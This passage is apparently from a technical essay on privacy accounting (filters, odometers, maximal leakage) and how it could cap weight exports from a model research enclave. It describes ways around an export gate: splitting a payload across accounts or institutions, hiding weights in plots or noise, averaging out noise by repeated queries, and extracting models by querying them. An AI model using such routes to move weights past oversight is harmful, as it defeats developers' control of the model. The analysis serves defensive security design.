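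Their example is a program that keeps asking questions until a noisy answer exceeds a threshold. It might stop after two questions or run for a very long time, so its total epsilon cannot be fixed in advance. If it stops after *k* questions, putting *k* into a composition formula that assumes a preset number of questions is not justified, because *k* depended on the answers.

Under basic composition, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the epsilons actually used, because the loss from each release is at most that release's epsilon, whatever came before. This holds even when the analyst sets each epsilon after studying all earlier answers.

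The advanced composition formula limits the chance that the total privacy loss is too high after a number of releases fixed in advance. This guarantee doesn't hold if the analyst decides when to stop along the way, because they can watch the evidence build up and stop when it is unusually strong. If the bound fails with probability one in a million at each of 10,000 possible stopping points, the chance that it fails at least once could be as high as 1%. The real figure is much lower, because the total changes little from one release to the next, but it can still exceed one in a million.

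Rogers and colleagues defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter starts with a fixed budget of epsilon and delta. Before each release, it takes the epsilon and delta of the new request and of all earlier ones, and outputs either "continue" or "halt". The whole interaction then satisfies differential privacy with the budgeted epsilon and delta, however the analyst behaves. A privacy odometer has no budget and instead gives a running upper bound on the privacy loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is correct at every moment, so the analyst can stop at any time and rely on it.

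An odometer's guarantee is harder to meet than a filter's, because a filter only has to keep the total from passing one fixed limit, while an odometer has to be right at every possible stopping point. Rogers and colleagues proved this by constructing an analyst who stops as soon as the loss is unusually high, and showing that no odometer can match the advanced formula against that analyst. Their own odometer is worse than the formula by a factor that grows no faster than √(ln ln *n*) for a database of *n* records, which is about 1.6 for a million records. The gap disappears when δ is much smaller than 1/*n*, as it usually is in practice.

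Under their filter, the required budget grows at the same rate as under the advanced formula, but with larger constants. Allowing the 10,000 releases at 0.01 requires a budget of about 8.6.

Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, removed that extra cost. If δ is zero for each release, their filter lets the analyst continue as long as

√(2 ln(1/δ) × Σε²) + ½ Σε² ≤ ε_budget

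where Σε² is the sum of the squared epsilons, including the next one. For the 10,000 releases this sum is 1, so the budget has to be about 5.8. That is the same total as a sharpened advanced formula gives when the analyst fixes every cost beforehand.

The sum of squared epsilons replaces the number of releases, so nobody has to plan that number in advance. The proof treats the accumulated loss as a gambler's winnings. Whitehouse and colleagues combine the losses and their squared epsilons into a quantity that can't rise on average, whatever the analyst asks next. A gambler can't make such a game profitable on average by choosing when to stop, and this limits how often the loss can be high when the filter halts.

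They also give three odometers. The filter odometer is most accurate near one total chosen in advance. The mixture odometer is less accurate there but reasonably close over a wider range. The stitched odometer grows most slowly in the long run. The table applies their formulas to releases at ε = 0.01 with δ of one in a million.

| Method | 400 releases | 10,000 releases | 40,000 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
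| Simple addition | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| Sharpened advanced formula, number fixed in advance | 1.1 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| Filter odometer, set for 10,000 releases | 2.8 | 5.8 | 15.1 |
| Mixture odometer | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.4 |
| Stitched odometer | 1.2 | 6.6 | 14.3 |

The mixture and stitched odometers also have settings that shift where they are most accurate, so other settings would give somewhat different figures. No odometer is best everywhere, because a bound that is tight early has to be looser later. Whitehouse and colleagues conjecture that theirs can't be improved much. A filter is the better choice for a data holder who knows the acceptable total.

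*DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) builds both tools into a working Python library. The library works out how strongly each calculation depends on the sensitive data and adds the privacy loss to an odometer whenever a program releases a noisy result. In one example, a program counts the rows of a table twice, at ε = 1 each time, and the odometer reads 2. The library is designed for programmers who are "honest but fallible". A malicious programmer can use Python's own features to bypass it and read the data directly, which makes the account worthless.

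### Exact accounting and its limits

The epsilon of 5.8 in the worked case is still too high. The total privacy loss from the 10,000 biased answers closely follows a bell curve, and calculating epsilon directly from that curve gives about 4.9 at the same delta. Software can do this for other analyses by combining the full privacy loss distributions of all the releases, provided the analyst fixes their privacy parameters in advance.

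An obvious way to make this adaptive can fail, as two groups independently showed in February 2026 (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*; Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026, *f-Differential Privacy Filters*). This filter combines the distributions of all releases so far with that of the next request, and halts if the result would exceed the budget.

A full description of privacy is a curve instead of a single number. Suppose an attacker tries to tell whether a person is in the database. For each rate of false alarms the attacker accepts, the curve gives the share of real cases the attacker must miss. Two requests, A and B, may have curves that cross, so that A reveals more to an attacker who accepts few false alarms and B reveals more to one who accepts many. After an earlier release, the filter checks that A and B would each fit the budget. But an attacker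 who chooses between them based on the earlier answer can do better than one who always makes the same choice, and the filter doesn't check for this.

Tran and colleagues found the same failure with a method common in private machine learning, which draws a random sample of records, computes a result and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. Regehr and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the filter is safe for every budget only if, of any two possible combinations of requests, one reveals at least as much as the other to every kind of attacker. Gaussian noise without sampling meets this requirement. A single number, μ, describes how much each request reveals, and the squares of these numbers add up.

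Regehr and colleagues showed that for requests with symmetric privacy losses, which include many common ones, the true epsilon and delta exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They don't know whether this logarithmic factor is necessary.

They also offer a fix that tracks the remaining budget instead of the amount used. After each release, the filter replaces the remaining budget with a smaller one, chosen so that the release and the new budget together fit within the old budget. Any filter that follows this rule is valid. With a Gaussian budget and many small requests, their version allows about 1.57 times as many requests as the older Gaussian filter, nearly as many as if the analyst had fixed in advance how much of the budget each request would use.

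### What the filter can use

The filters described so far use a bound on the privacy loss of each analysis but ignore the answers. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) examines how much a filter loses by ignoring information, and distinguishes three levels. A spec-level filter uses only the rules for choosing analyses, which the data holder fixes before the work begins. A mechanism-level filter also uses the analyses selected so far, including the one about to run. A realisation-level filter also uses the actual requests and answers.

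They measure a filter by the average number of releases it allows in the worst case, after excluding the longest fraction δ of runs. Without this exclusion, the measure would be meaningless, because a filter could refuse every release most of the time, allow a billion releases with probability δ, and still satisfy differential privacy.

Each step up the hierarchy can increase the number of releases without limit. In one example, the first analysis is safe, but each release has a one in a thousand chance of making the next analysis publish the whole database. The permitted δ is one in a billion. A mechanism-level filter can check each analysis before it runs and stop before the dangerous one, so it allows at least 631 releases on average. A spec-level filter must fix the number of releases in advance, and a second release carries a risk a million times δ, so it allows at most 1.001 releases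 on average.

In another example, most releases lose nothing, but roughly one in a thousand uses up the whole budget of ε = 1. A realisation-level filter uses the answers, so it can stop after the first release with a loss, and it allows at least 415 releases on average. A mechanism-level filter doesn't use the answers, so it has to account for the possibility that two releases in a row each used up the budget. The chance of that is about one in a million, far above a δ of one in a billion, so the filter allows at most 1.54 releases on average.

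Odometers benefit in the same way. In one example, the expected peak gap between the reading and the true loss grows with the square root of the number of releases for any mechanism-level odometer, but stays at 2 or less with a realisation-level odometer. Taylor and colleagues chose these examples to make the differences extreme, and note that richer information may help very little in other cases.

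Using the answers is also easy to get wrong. In *Realisation-Level Privacy Filtering*, Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon (April 2026) consider a seemingly sensible rule. Before each release, it uses the loss so far to calculate the chance that the next release will push the total above epsilon, and it allows the release if that chance is at most δ.

Suppose each release publishes the whole database with probability one in a million and otherwise returns a blank, and δ is also one in a million. The first release passes the check. If it returns a blank, the loss so far is zero, so the next release passes too, and this continues until a release publishes the database. The chance of exposure reaches one half after about 693,000 releases and approaches certainty if the analyst continues. The rule doesn't count the risk from past releases that returned blanks. A filter that added up the deltas would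 have halted after one release.

The same paper has a valid filter that does use the realised loss. It decides whether to accept request *i* + 1 before taking answer *i* into account, so that the decision to halt can't depend on the latest answer. The data holder also divides δ between two kinds of risk:

δ̃ + θ × (1 − δ̃) × N ≤ δ

Here δ̃ is the risk allowed in a single release, θ is the chance that an unexpected answer makes the look-ahead check wrong, and *N* is the maximum number of releases. If each release exposes the database with a probability of one hundredth of δ, this condition stops the series after about a hundred releases, roughly the same point as adding up the deltas would. The data holder again has to choose *N* in advance, though *N* can be very large if θ is small. If θ is zero, the check has to pass for every possible answer, and the condition no longer limits *N*.

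The November paper shows that the problem goes beyond one badly chosen rule. Taylor and colleagues consider filters that decide using only the loss so far, the next analysis and the rules for all future analyses, without counting steps or using randomness. They prove that no such filter can be safe in every case and also pass a very weak test of usefulness, which is to allow at least one release wherever some valid filter could allow any number. After a blank answer, the filter's inputs may be unchanged, so it has to make the same decision again. It must therefore either refuse the first release or keep allowing releases for as long as the answers are blank.

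One solution is to count the releases, and another is to let the filter make some decisions at random. Randomness can also increase the number of releases without limit at each of the three levels. In the examples that prove this, differential privacy permits a risky step only with a certain probability. A filter that makes no random choices can't take that step because it has no event of the right probability to base it on.

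## Which parts of privacy accounting carry over to weights

A developer who runs an enclave seems to need exactly what a privacy filter provides. Many people query the same secret over months, choosing new questions in light of earlier answers. Each answer reveals a little, and the queries have to stop before the total loss gets too high. The theorems of differential privacy already cover researchers who plan nothing in advance. Rogers and colleagues even mention a case much like a shared enclave, in which many analysts study one dataset "while only loosely coordinating with one another". The developer could therefore assign each export an epsilon, use a filter to limit the total, and rely on published proofs for the guarantee.

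Model weights are a different kind of secret from the records that privacy accounting was designed to protect. *Information Laundering for Model Privacy* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes data privacy, which protects raw records, from model privacy, which protects an already trained model. Some rules of differential privacy hold for any secret, but others depend on the secret being a database of records about separate people.

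### Rules that hold for any secret

Simple addition carries over to weights. It stays valid for exported bits, as it does for epsilons, no matter how researchers choose their next request. The export filter therefore only needs to check that the running total plus the file's size stays within the budget. If 4.9 GB of a 5 GB budget is used, the filter can release a 100 MB file but not a 200 MB file.

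The running total also serves as the odometer. The gap that Rogers and colleagues found between filters and odometers appears only when an analyst seeks a tighter bound than addition gives, so a developer who just adds needs only one counter.

As in privacy accounting, post-processing uses no additional budget. Suppose a researcher exports 200 MB of activations and trains a model on them outside the enclave. The ledger doesn't count that model, however large it is. If the researcher trains the same model inside the enclave and exports it, the ledger has to count its full size. Training inside may still use less budget if the researcher doesn't need the activations for anything else. A 20 MB model, for example, uses a tenth of the budget that the activations would.

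### Which weight files are neighbours

Differential privacy compares neighbouring databases, so the developer has to decide which weight files count as neighbours.

Suppose two files are neighbours if they differ in one parameter. Changing the parameters one at a time then gives a guarantee for the whole file. Each change alters the probability of any export by at most a factor of e^ε, so *k* changes alter it by at most a factor of e^(kε). This rule, called group privacy, weakens the guarantee only slightly for a family of four in a medical database. But a 1 TB file with two bytes per parameter has 500 billion parameters, so an epsilon of 0.01 for each becomes 5 billion for the file.

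The noise is a bigger obstacle than the multiplication. It has to mask the largest change that any one parameter could cause, and in a common two-byte format a parameter can be as large as 10^38. One such value in the wrong place can ruin everything the model computes, so the noise would have to be about as large as the results themselves.

Alternatively, any two weight files could count as neighbours, which is called local differential privacy. Epsilon then applies to the whole file without multiplication, but every export has to be almost as likely under the developer's model as under a file of random numbers. If a researcher asks whether the model passes a certain test, a gate with an epsilon of 1 can give the true answer at most 73% of the time. A small epsilon therefore prevents researchers from learning how this model differs from others, which is what they come to the enclave to find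 out.

Such a strict standard limits what an outsider can learn from each possible output, however improbable. Issa and colleagues say it suits a designer who tolerates no risk of disclosure, and they give medical data as a case where even unlikely disclosures are unacceptable. Maximal leakage averages over the outputs, so a limit on it still allows a disastrous disclosure if the output that causes it is rare enough.

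For weights, limiting the average leakage is good enough, because if exports stop even a gigabyte short of the payload, the chance that the whole payload leaks is negligible.

Privacy researchers have relaxed the definition for a similar reason. In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) consider a business that trains a model on its own data and wants to keep the model from leaking secrets in that data. They argue that differential privacy may be stricter than necessary when the business owns the data it protects. Instead, they limit the probability that an outsider can reconstruct a secret. Their method sets how often each training example is used based on how much protection each secret needs, and it clearly outperformed standard private training on the whole dataset. A developer guarding its own weights is in much the same position as that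 business.

### From epsilon to bits

If any two weight files are neighbours, epsilon does limit maximal leakage. The proof takes four steps.

1. Pick any weight file and call it *x*₀. For every export *y* and every other file *x*, differential privacy requires P(y|x) ≤ e^ε × P(y|x₀).
2. The largest probability that any file gives to *y* is therefore at most e^ε × P(y|x₀).
3. Add these largest probabilities over all possible exports. The total is at most e^ε, because the probabilities under *x*₀ add up to one.
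4. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of that total, so it is at most ε.

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is 1.44 bits, so the leakage is at most 1.44 × ε bits. Issa and colleagues prove the same inequality through an intermediate measure, and add that epsilon overstates the leakage unless the export is independent of the secret.

But a small leakage doesn't imply a small epsilon. The table gives the leakage and epsilon for some simple exports, where any two weight files count as neighbours.

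| Export | Epsilon | Limit implied by epsilon | Maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answer, true 50.25% of the time | 0.01 | 0.014 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Yes/no answer, true 73% of the time | 1 | 1.4 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Yes/no answer, true 99% of the time | 4.6 | 6.6 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Yes/no answer, always true | Unbounded | None | 1 bit |
| Score from 0 to 100 with Laplace noise of scale 0.5 | 200 | 289 bits | 6.7 bits |
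| Score from 0 to 100, rounded to a whole number | Unbounded | None | 6.7 bits |

The inequality also converts a budget into an epsilon. A budget of 5 GB is 40 billion bits, or about 28 billion nats, so a filter with an epsilon of 28 billion would guarantee that leakage stays within the budget. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi 2016) trained neural networks within what it calls a modest, "single-digit" privacy budget. Applied to a whole weight file, an epsilon of 9 allows 13 bits of leakage. A benchmark score with one decimal place carries nearly 10 bits, so two scores would exceed the model's lifetime budget.

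An epsilon of 28 billion would be absurd in a medical database, because it would let the odds on a patient's diagnosis shift by a factor with twelve billion digits. Customary values of epsilon limit how far the odds about one person can move, and those odds are often near even to begin with. But an outsider who needs 400 billion bits starts from odds so long that receiving 40 billion bits still leaves no realistic chance of guessing the weights. Experience with epsilon in databases therefore doesn't help a developer choose a budget for weights.

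Dividing 28 billion among 500 billion parameters gives an epsilon of about 0.055 each, which looks like a respectable privacy setting only because the model has so many parameters. The same 5 GB budget for a model with 100 billion parameters would give 0.28 each, although an outsider would get the same number of bits.

### Exact results and small losses

Most research exports are exact. Suppose a program without randomness produces file A from one set of weights and file B from another. The first set can never produce file B, so the ratio of file B's probabilities under the two sets is infinite, and so is epsilon. Delta would have to be 1 to allow for this, because the second set produces file B every time. Yet if those are the only two files the program can produce, the export leaks just one bit.

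Adding randomness doesn't necessarily make epsilon finite. Issa and colleagues give the example of a channel that sometimes delivers a secret bit and sometimes returns a blank. If it returns a blank half the time, it leaks 0.58 bits, but epsilon is still infinite because a delivered 1 rules out a 0. Similarly, *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a study of how neural networks memorise secrets in their training data, found that the networks it tested did not memorise the data when trained with added noise, even where the accounting method returned an infinite epsilon.

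Advanced composition also saves nothing for exact exports, because its saving depends on positive and negative random losses partly cancelling. For any two weight files, an exact export's loss is zero if both would produce it and infinite if only the real one would, so there are no negative losses to offset the positive ones.

This saving does not apply to leakage measured in bits, even when exports are noisy. Suppose a secret consists of 10,000 random bits, and the gate answers one question about each bit, truthfully with probability 50.25%. Each answer has an epsilon of 0.01. The filter of Whitehouse and colleagues gives a total epsilon of 5.8, with a delta of one in a million, and multiplying by 1.44 to convert to bits would suggest a limit of 8.4 bits. The true leakage is 72 bits, because each answer leaks 0.0072 bits and, as Issa and colleagues prove, leakage about independent parts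 of a secret adds up exactly.

The two figures are consistent because the total of 5.8 allows a one-in-a-million exception (the delta), while the proof that links epsilon to leakage allows none. An outsider's chance of guessing a whole weight file is so small that even a one-in-a-million exception could raise it enormously. For weights, a developer can therefore convert epsilon to a leakage limit only when delta is zero, and has to add up the epsilons of separate releases.

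### Separate layers add up

Suppose a hospital has fifty wards and publishes a noisy count of smokers in each, with an epsilon of 0.1 per count. The total epsilon is 0.1 rather than 5, because each patient belongs to one ward and changing one patient's record alters only one count. This rule is called parallel composition. When releases cover disjoint groups of records, the total privacy loss is only the largest single loss, so it is possible to publish detailed statistics with little privacy loss.

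Applying the rule to weights would be dangerous. Suppose a payload has fifty layers of 1 GB each, and fifty researchers each export a different layer. A ledger that followed parallel composition would record 1 GB, but anyone who collected the files would have all 50 GB. The ledger has to add exports about different parts of a model because together they rebuild it.

Repetition also affects the two kinds of release differently. If the hospital publishes fifty counts of the same ward with fresh noise each time, the epsilons add up to 5, but fifty identical copies of one exported layer leak little more than a single copy. Privacy rules would thus overestimate the leakage from repeated exports and underestimate it for exports that complement one another.

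*Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* (2020) draws the same distinction for a different purpose. It starts from maximal leakage, which concerns the whole dataset, and develops a measure for single entries because privacy attacks on machine learning often target those. A developer worried about theft of the complete model needs a measure that covers the whole, so maximal leakage fits.

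### Harm from less than a full copy

Each leaked private record does harm on its own. A leaked diagnosis fully harms the patient even if no one else's record leaks. Weight theft is mostly thought to do harm only past a threshold, because a model with large gaps in it doesn't work. A budget of billions of bits is defensible only if that assumption holds.

It is open to challenge, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how useful a stolen fraction of a large model would be. A thief who wants only one narrow ability may not even need the weights. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares attacks that copy small image classifiers by querying them. With suitable images of their own, attackers needed fewer than 10,000 labels from the classifier. These classifiers sort images into ten classes, so each label carries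 at most 3.3 bits, and 10,000 labels come to about 4 kilobytes.

An attacker who starts with less information has to get more from the model. An attack that used only synthetic images needed 2 million to 20 million answers, and each answer had to include the model's scores for all ten classes. At four bytes a score, 20 million answers take up 800 MB.

A classifier for small images is much simpler than a general language model, so these amounts are a poor guide to how much a thief would need to export to copy a language model. But they show that a copy of one skill can fit into a very small export when the thief supplies the rest. *Model Privacy* (2025), a framework for studying such attacks, treats the function that the model computes as the secret. Every answer then reveals part of the secret, and harm accumulates gradually, as it does with a database. A narrow skill may take fewer bits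 to copy than a single approved file contains, in which case no workable limit on total exports would prevent the loss.

### When noise is worth adding

Noise does the least damage to averages. A benchmark of 1,000 questions already has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points when a model gets half of them right. Laplace noise with a scale of half a point has a standard deviation of 0.7 points and would hardly change the conclusions. The noise would reduce the leakage from a score with one decimal place from nearly 10 bits to 6.7.

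Rounding the score to a whole number works better than adding noise. It leaves 101 possible values, which also leak 6.7 bits, and the error is never more than half a point. Issa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the settings they analyse, where adding independent noise to each output performs worse than schemes based on quantisation (rounding to a coarser scale). Either method reduces the leakage from a benchmark score by about three bits, while the file's name, length and similar details may leak more than a hundred.

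Activations offer a larger saving. A 200 MB file holds 100 million 16-bit values. If the gate rounds each value to one of 101 levels, the file uses about 83 MB of the budget. Adding Laplace noise with a scale of 1/200 of the range would reduce the leakage to the same amount, but the noisy file would have a differential privacy epsilon of 20 billion. Lowering epsilon to a customary value would destroy the data, because each of the 100 million values would need noise vastly larger than its range.

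Whether researchers can accept even mild noise depends on their question. Mild noise has little effect on an average over thousands of tokens, since the errors largely cancel, but it may obscure small differences between individual activations. A researcher who needs only the average would do better to calculate it inside the enclave and export the result. For a layer with 10,000 numbers, the average takes up 20 KB, compared with 200 MB for the individual activations.

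The gate has to do the rounding or add the noise itself, because a malicious program could replace the random digits with pieces of the weights. Testing the program many times wouldn't reliably establish how much it leaks. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows without limit as the probability of the rarest possible secret falls. They recommend designing systems that people can analyse mathematically.

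Fresh noise also protects less as queries accumulate, because an attacker can average it out. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that recovers the parameters of models whose answers contain privacy noise. A logistic regression model with *n* inputs has *n* + 1 unknown coefficients, so the attacker prepares *n* + 1 independent questions, asks each one several times, averages the answers and solves the resulting equations. To avoid wasting questions, the attacker starts with two copies of each and keeps doubling until the averages are precise enough. Colluding users can divide the questions among themselves.

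A gate could store its noisy answer and return the same one to anybody who repeats the question, though a slightly altered question would still get new noise. The analysis in *Model Privacy* covers defences of this kind because it allows any dependence between the errors in different answers. Noise is still the right tool for the separate problem of exports that might reveal personal records from the training data. Differential privacy protects the people in those records, and the developer can keep a differential privacy account alongside the budget in bits.

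### Privacy accounts for model theft

No published work appears to use differential privacy's accounting to limit the weights leaving an enclave. The closest attempts deal with customers who query a model through a public interface.

Dziedzic and colleagues keep a running total of the privacy loss from each user's questions and require more computation as that total rises. To estimate the loss, the developer trains a group of "teacher" models on separate parts of the training data and has them vote on the answer to each question. If nearly all agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data, so the loss is lower than when the vote is split. Before receiving an answer, the user has to find a string of characters whose hash (a scrambled fingerprint of fixed length) begins with a certain number of binary zeros. The number of zeros rises with the user's total privacy loss, and each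 extra zero doubles the expected work.

In tests with four datasets and eight attacks, the attackers' privacy cost rose up to seven times as fast as that of ordinary users. The puzzles made some attacks take up to 100 times as much work, while at most doubling the work for ordinary users. The scheme keeps a running account of earlier requests but sets no limit on the total, so a patient attacker with enough processors can keep solving puzzles and getting answers.

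Yan and colleagues keep a running estimate of leakage to single users and colluding groups, and adjust the noise in later answers as the estimate changes. They tested this defence on logistic regression and neural network models.

Both systems measure how much the answers reveal about the training data and use that as a proxy for how much they reveal about the model. This is reasonable when a customer sees only answers, because a thief has to learn the model's behaviour from them. In an enclave, however, a researcher's program can read the weights directly and copy them into the pixels of a plot. Teacher models have nothing to vote on in that case, and a small privacy loss for the training data would not limit how many weights the plot contains.

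### Keys too large to steal

The bounded retrieval model in cryptography, which Alwen, Dodis and Wichs survey, addresses a problem much closer to the enclave. It assumes that malware on the computer that holds a secret key can read the whole key and calculate anything from it. The only restriction is on how much data the malware can send out. The model needs no noise or neighbours, and its limit is a number of bits, as in an export budget.

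*Big-Key Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Kane and Rogaway, 2016) gives a practical scheme for this setting. The key may be a terabyte of random bits. To encrypt a message, the sender picks a short random string and hashes it into a list of, say, 500 positions in the key. The sender then hashes the bits at those positions into a key of ordinary length, encrypts the message with it, and sends the random string along with the encrypted message. The large key takes up a lot of storage but barely slows encryption, because each message uses only a few of its bits.

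Suppose malware has sent out a tenth as many bits as the key contains. If it copied the first tenth of the key, a thief would know one position in ten and guess the others. The thief would get each bit right with probability 55%, and all 500 right with probability about 2^−431. If the malware instead sent a summary of the whole key, made with an error-correcting code, those probabilities would rise to about 68% and 2^−274. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway proved that no strategy does substantially better.

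*Format Preserving Encryption in the Bounded Retrieval Model* (Morris, Oberschelp and Santhakumar, 2023) explains why such schemes work. A short leaked message is consistent with a vast number of keys, so many individual bits of the key remain hard to predict, and a random sample of bits will nearly always include many of these. The paper presents a scheme whose encrypted messages are no longer than the originals. In its example, the scheme remains secure after about 125 GB of a 1 TB key has leaked, even against an attacker who has seen roughly a billion random messages with their encrypted versions.

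This security comes from how Bellare, Kane and Rogaway chose to use the key. Every message requires a fresh sample from the entire key, so a thief who lacks a large part of it fails almost every time. Training doesn't give weights this property, and a developer has to take the model as training left it. If exports stop 1 GB short of a 50 GB payload, the thief lacks a complete copy but may have most of a working model, and might repair the rest with further training.

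A random key also can't be compressed, by construction. *The Blob* (Škorić and Michiels, 2020) contrasts large random keys with white-box cryptography, which disguises a short key inside a very large program. An attacker who extracts the key can shrink that program to 128 bits. The paper's own design avoids this by filling a large table with random data, and a later message may need any entry in it. Model weights are more like the white-box program, because the file is large but nobody can prove that a much smaller equivalent doesn't exist.

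Even if the weights were stored in a form that is useless until complete, a researcher's program could still read the ordinary weights, because the model has to run inside the enclave and they are in memory when it does.

Morris and colleagues point out that, even with a perfect big-key scheme, malware can encrypt a message of the attacker's choice and send out the result instead of any part of the key. The attacker can recognise that message later. No scheme can prevent this if the permitted leakage is longer than one message, so Morris and colleagues prove security only for messages chosen at random. A visiting researcher could similarly have the model write a valuable program inside the enclave and then export the program, which would use a few kilobytes of the budget without exporting any of the weights.

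## Whose exports should be added together

The counting bound applies to one set of exports at a time. A ledger that covers a single researcher limits what an outsider could learn from that researcher's files, but not what the outsider could learn by combining them with colleagues' files. The developer therefore has to decide whose exports count toward the same total.

### What each ledger limits

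A developer could keep a ledger for each session, project, person or institution, or one ledger for everyone. A session lasts from login to logout. A project is research that the developer has approved, with a named team. An institution is the researchers' employer, and "everyone" means all people who have ever had access.

If each of *N* holders has a separate limit of *c*, up to *N* × *c* can leave in total, and gathering a payload of size *P* takes at least *P*/*c* holders. The table applies a limit of 5 GB per holder to the enclave with forty researchers at five institutions, assuming the developer has approved twenty projects. It covers the 50 GB payload used so far and a 10 GB payload, the low end of Brown and colleagues' estimate for a 1 TB model.

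| Who gets a 5 GB limit | Most that can leave in total | Holders needed for 50 GB | Holders needed for 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session | No limit | 10 | 2 |
| Each project | 100 GB | 10 | 2 |
| Each person | 200 GB | 10 | 2 |
| Each institution | 25 GB | Out of reach | 2 |
| Everyone together | 5 GB | Out of reach | Out of reach |

A session limit guards against a malfunctioning program, but a researcher who reaches it can log in again. One person could open ten sessions in a day, which is enough to export the payload. Project limits have a milder form of this weakness, because a team can split one piece of research into two applications. But they help a reviewer notice when exports don't fit the stated question, such as gigabytes from a project that needs only benchmark scores.

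The institutional limit is safe at 50 GB only because there are five institutions. If the developer admitted five more, the total would rise to 50 GB. A common limit below the payload is safe no matter who pools their exports or how many people join.

Personal limits can achieve the same result if they add up to less than the payload. With 1.2 GB each, forty people can export at most 48 GB. But if two of them leave and their successors start with new ledgers, the total can reach 50.4 GB, even though no more than forty people have access at once. Small personal limits are therefore safe only if the developer also limits how many people ever receive one.

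A researcher who exports 200 MB a week would use up a personal limit of 5 GB in 25 weeks. Eight colleagues exporting at the same rate would use up an institutional limit of 5 GB in just over three weeks. A 5 GB limit shared by all forty researchers would run out in the first week, after 25 of them had exported 200 MB each.

### Personal, institutional and common budgets

With personal budgets, the developer knows who exported what, so if a file turns out to contain hidden weights, an investigator knows whose other files to check. A dishonest researcher acting alone can export at most a tenth of a 50 GB payload under the 5 GB limit. Researchers can also plan around their own budgets, since nobody else can use them up.

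An institutional budget covers the people who can most easily pool their exports. Colleagues share disks, servers and system administrators, so one break-in may expose everyone's files. A shared budget also gives the employer a reason to supervise exports, because when one person carelessly exports a 2 GB file, their colleagues can export less.

Equal institutional budgets treat researchers unequally. With 5 GB per institution, each member of a group of eight has 625 MB on average, while each member of a two-person laboratory has 2.5 GB. The developer could instead give every institution 625 MB per researcher, but an institution with eighty researchers would then receive 50 GB, the size of the whole payload, and researchers can pool their exports most easily within a single institution. The developer would also need to define an institution, because a university that registered three of its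 laboratories separately would have three budgets.

A common budget works without the developer knowing which researchers are working together, or even who they really are. It is the only arrangement here whose guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about how people behave. But each researcher's exports reduce what is left for everyone else, so the developer needs some way to ration the budget.

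### Why *k* accounts count as one

Privacy researchers have often made guarantees about each analyst separately, then found that the guarantees fail when analysts cooperate. Hsu, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation*, describe market researchers who query the same consumer database and want to hide their questions from competitors. An earlier method ensured that the answers given to any one analyst revealed little about the others' questions. But it did not cover several analysts' combined answers, so it failed if analysts colluded or one analyst registered several accounts. Hsu, Roth and Ullman's methods extend the guarantee to the combined answers given to all the other analysts.

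Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, proves a general version of this point for services that let chatbots search a customer's documents. A group controls *k* accounts, each of which may ask *n* questions. The group pools the answers and chooses each question in light of all earlier answers, while keeping each account within its limit. For any such group, a single analyst with *k* × *n* questions can get answers with exactly the same probabilities. The proof merges the accounts' questions into one sequence, in the order the group asked them.

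The result holds only if all the accounts search the same documents. Other customers learn nothing about those documents from their own accounts unless the service's access controls have failed. In a research enclave everybody studies the same weights, so the condition is met and ten researchers with 5 GB each are equivalent to one researcher with 50 GB.

Burnat also calculates how fast leakage grows if the service adds fresh Gaussian noise to each search score. Epsilon grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so an epsilon of 1 for one account becomes about 3.2 for ten and 7.1 for fifty. In a simulation with an epsilon of 4 per account, the attacker tried to tell whether an index contained a particular document, and succeeded 53.1% of the time with one account and 63.8% with twenty. Chance is 50%, so the margin over chance grew about 4.5 times, which is roughly the square root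 of twenty. The attack did much worse on an index of a million passages when the attacker saw only which documents the service returned. Twenty accounts then reached 53.9%, even at the weakest privacy setting.

Assuming square-root growth would be dangerous for weights. In Burnat's attack, every account asks the same question, whereas researchers who wanted to rebuild a model would each export a different part. Ten accounts would then extract ten times as much of the model as one account, not 3.2 times as much.

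Budgets also add up in web advertising, where browsers limit what each advertiser can learn about a user. *Cookie Monster* (Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the browser stores the ads a person sees and their later purchases, and gives each advertiser a separate epsilon budget for each period, such as a week. The paper proves that if several advertisers collude, their combined epsilon is at most twice the sum of their budgets, even if they interleave their queries and base each one on earlier answers.

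The factor of two comes from the advertisers' own knowledge. A shop already knows about purchases on its site, so the proof compares two possible histories that agree on those purchases. It moves from one history to an empty record, then to the other history, and each step uses the full budget. The factor disappears if no query uses events that any of the colluding advertisers already knows about. For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that the data do not change in response to earlier answers, which is true of a model that the developer has stopped training.

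### Separate ledgers can fail without collusion

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, dropped this assumption. It shows that one advertiser can learn more than its own budget permits even if every advertiser chooses its queries using only its own results. Suppose a news site shows an ad for either shoes or hats, depending on which shop bids more, and both shops base their bids on earlier measurements. The ads shown then depend on what both shops have learned, so the shoe shop's later measurements can contain some information about the hat shop's results. In the worst case, the excess grows in proportion to the number of advertisers.

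Researchers also learn from one another without conspiring, because they publish. If nine colleagues post activation files of up to 5 GB each alongside their papers, anyone can download them, including a tenth researcher whose ledger shows 5 GB. That researcher then has access to up to 50 GB, and so does any outsider who can obtain the tenth researcher's files. Personal ledgers record only who exported the data, so they can't be used to tell who has it once it is published.

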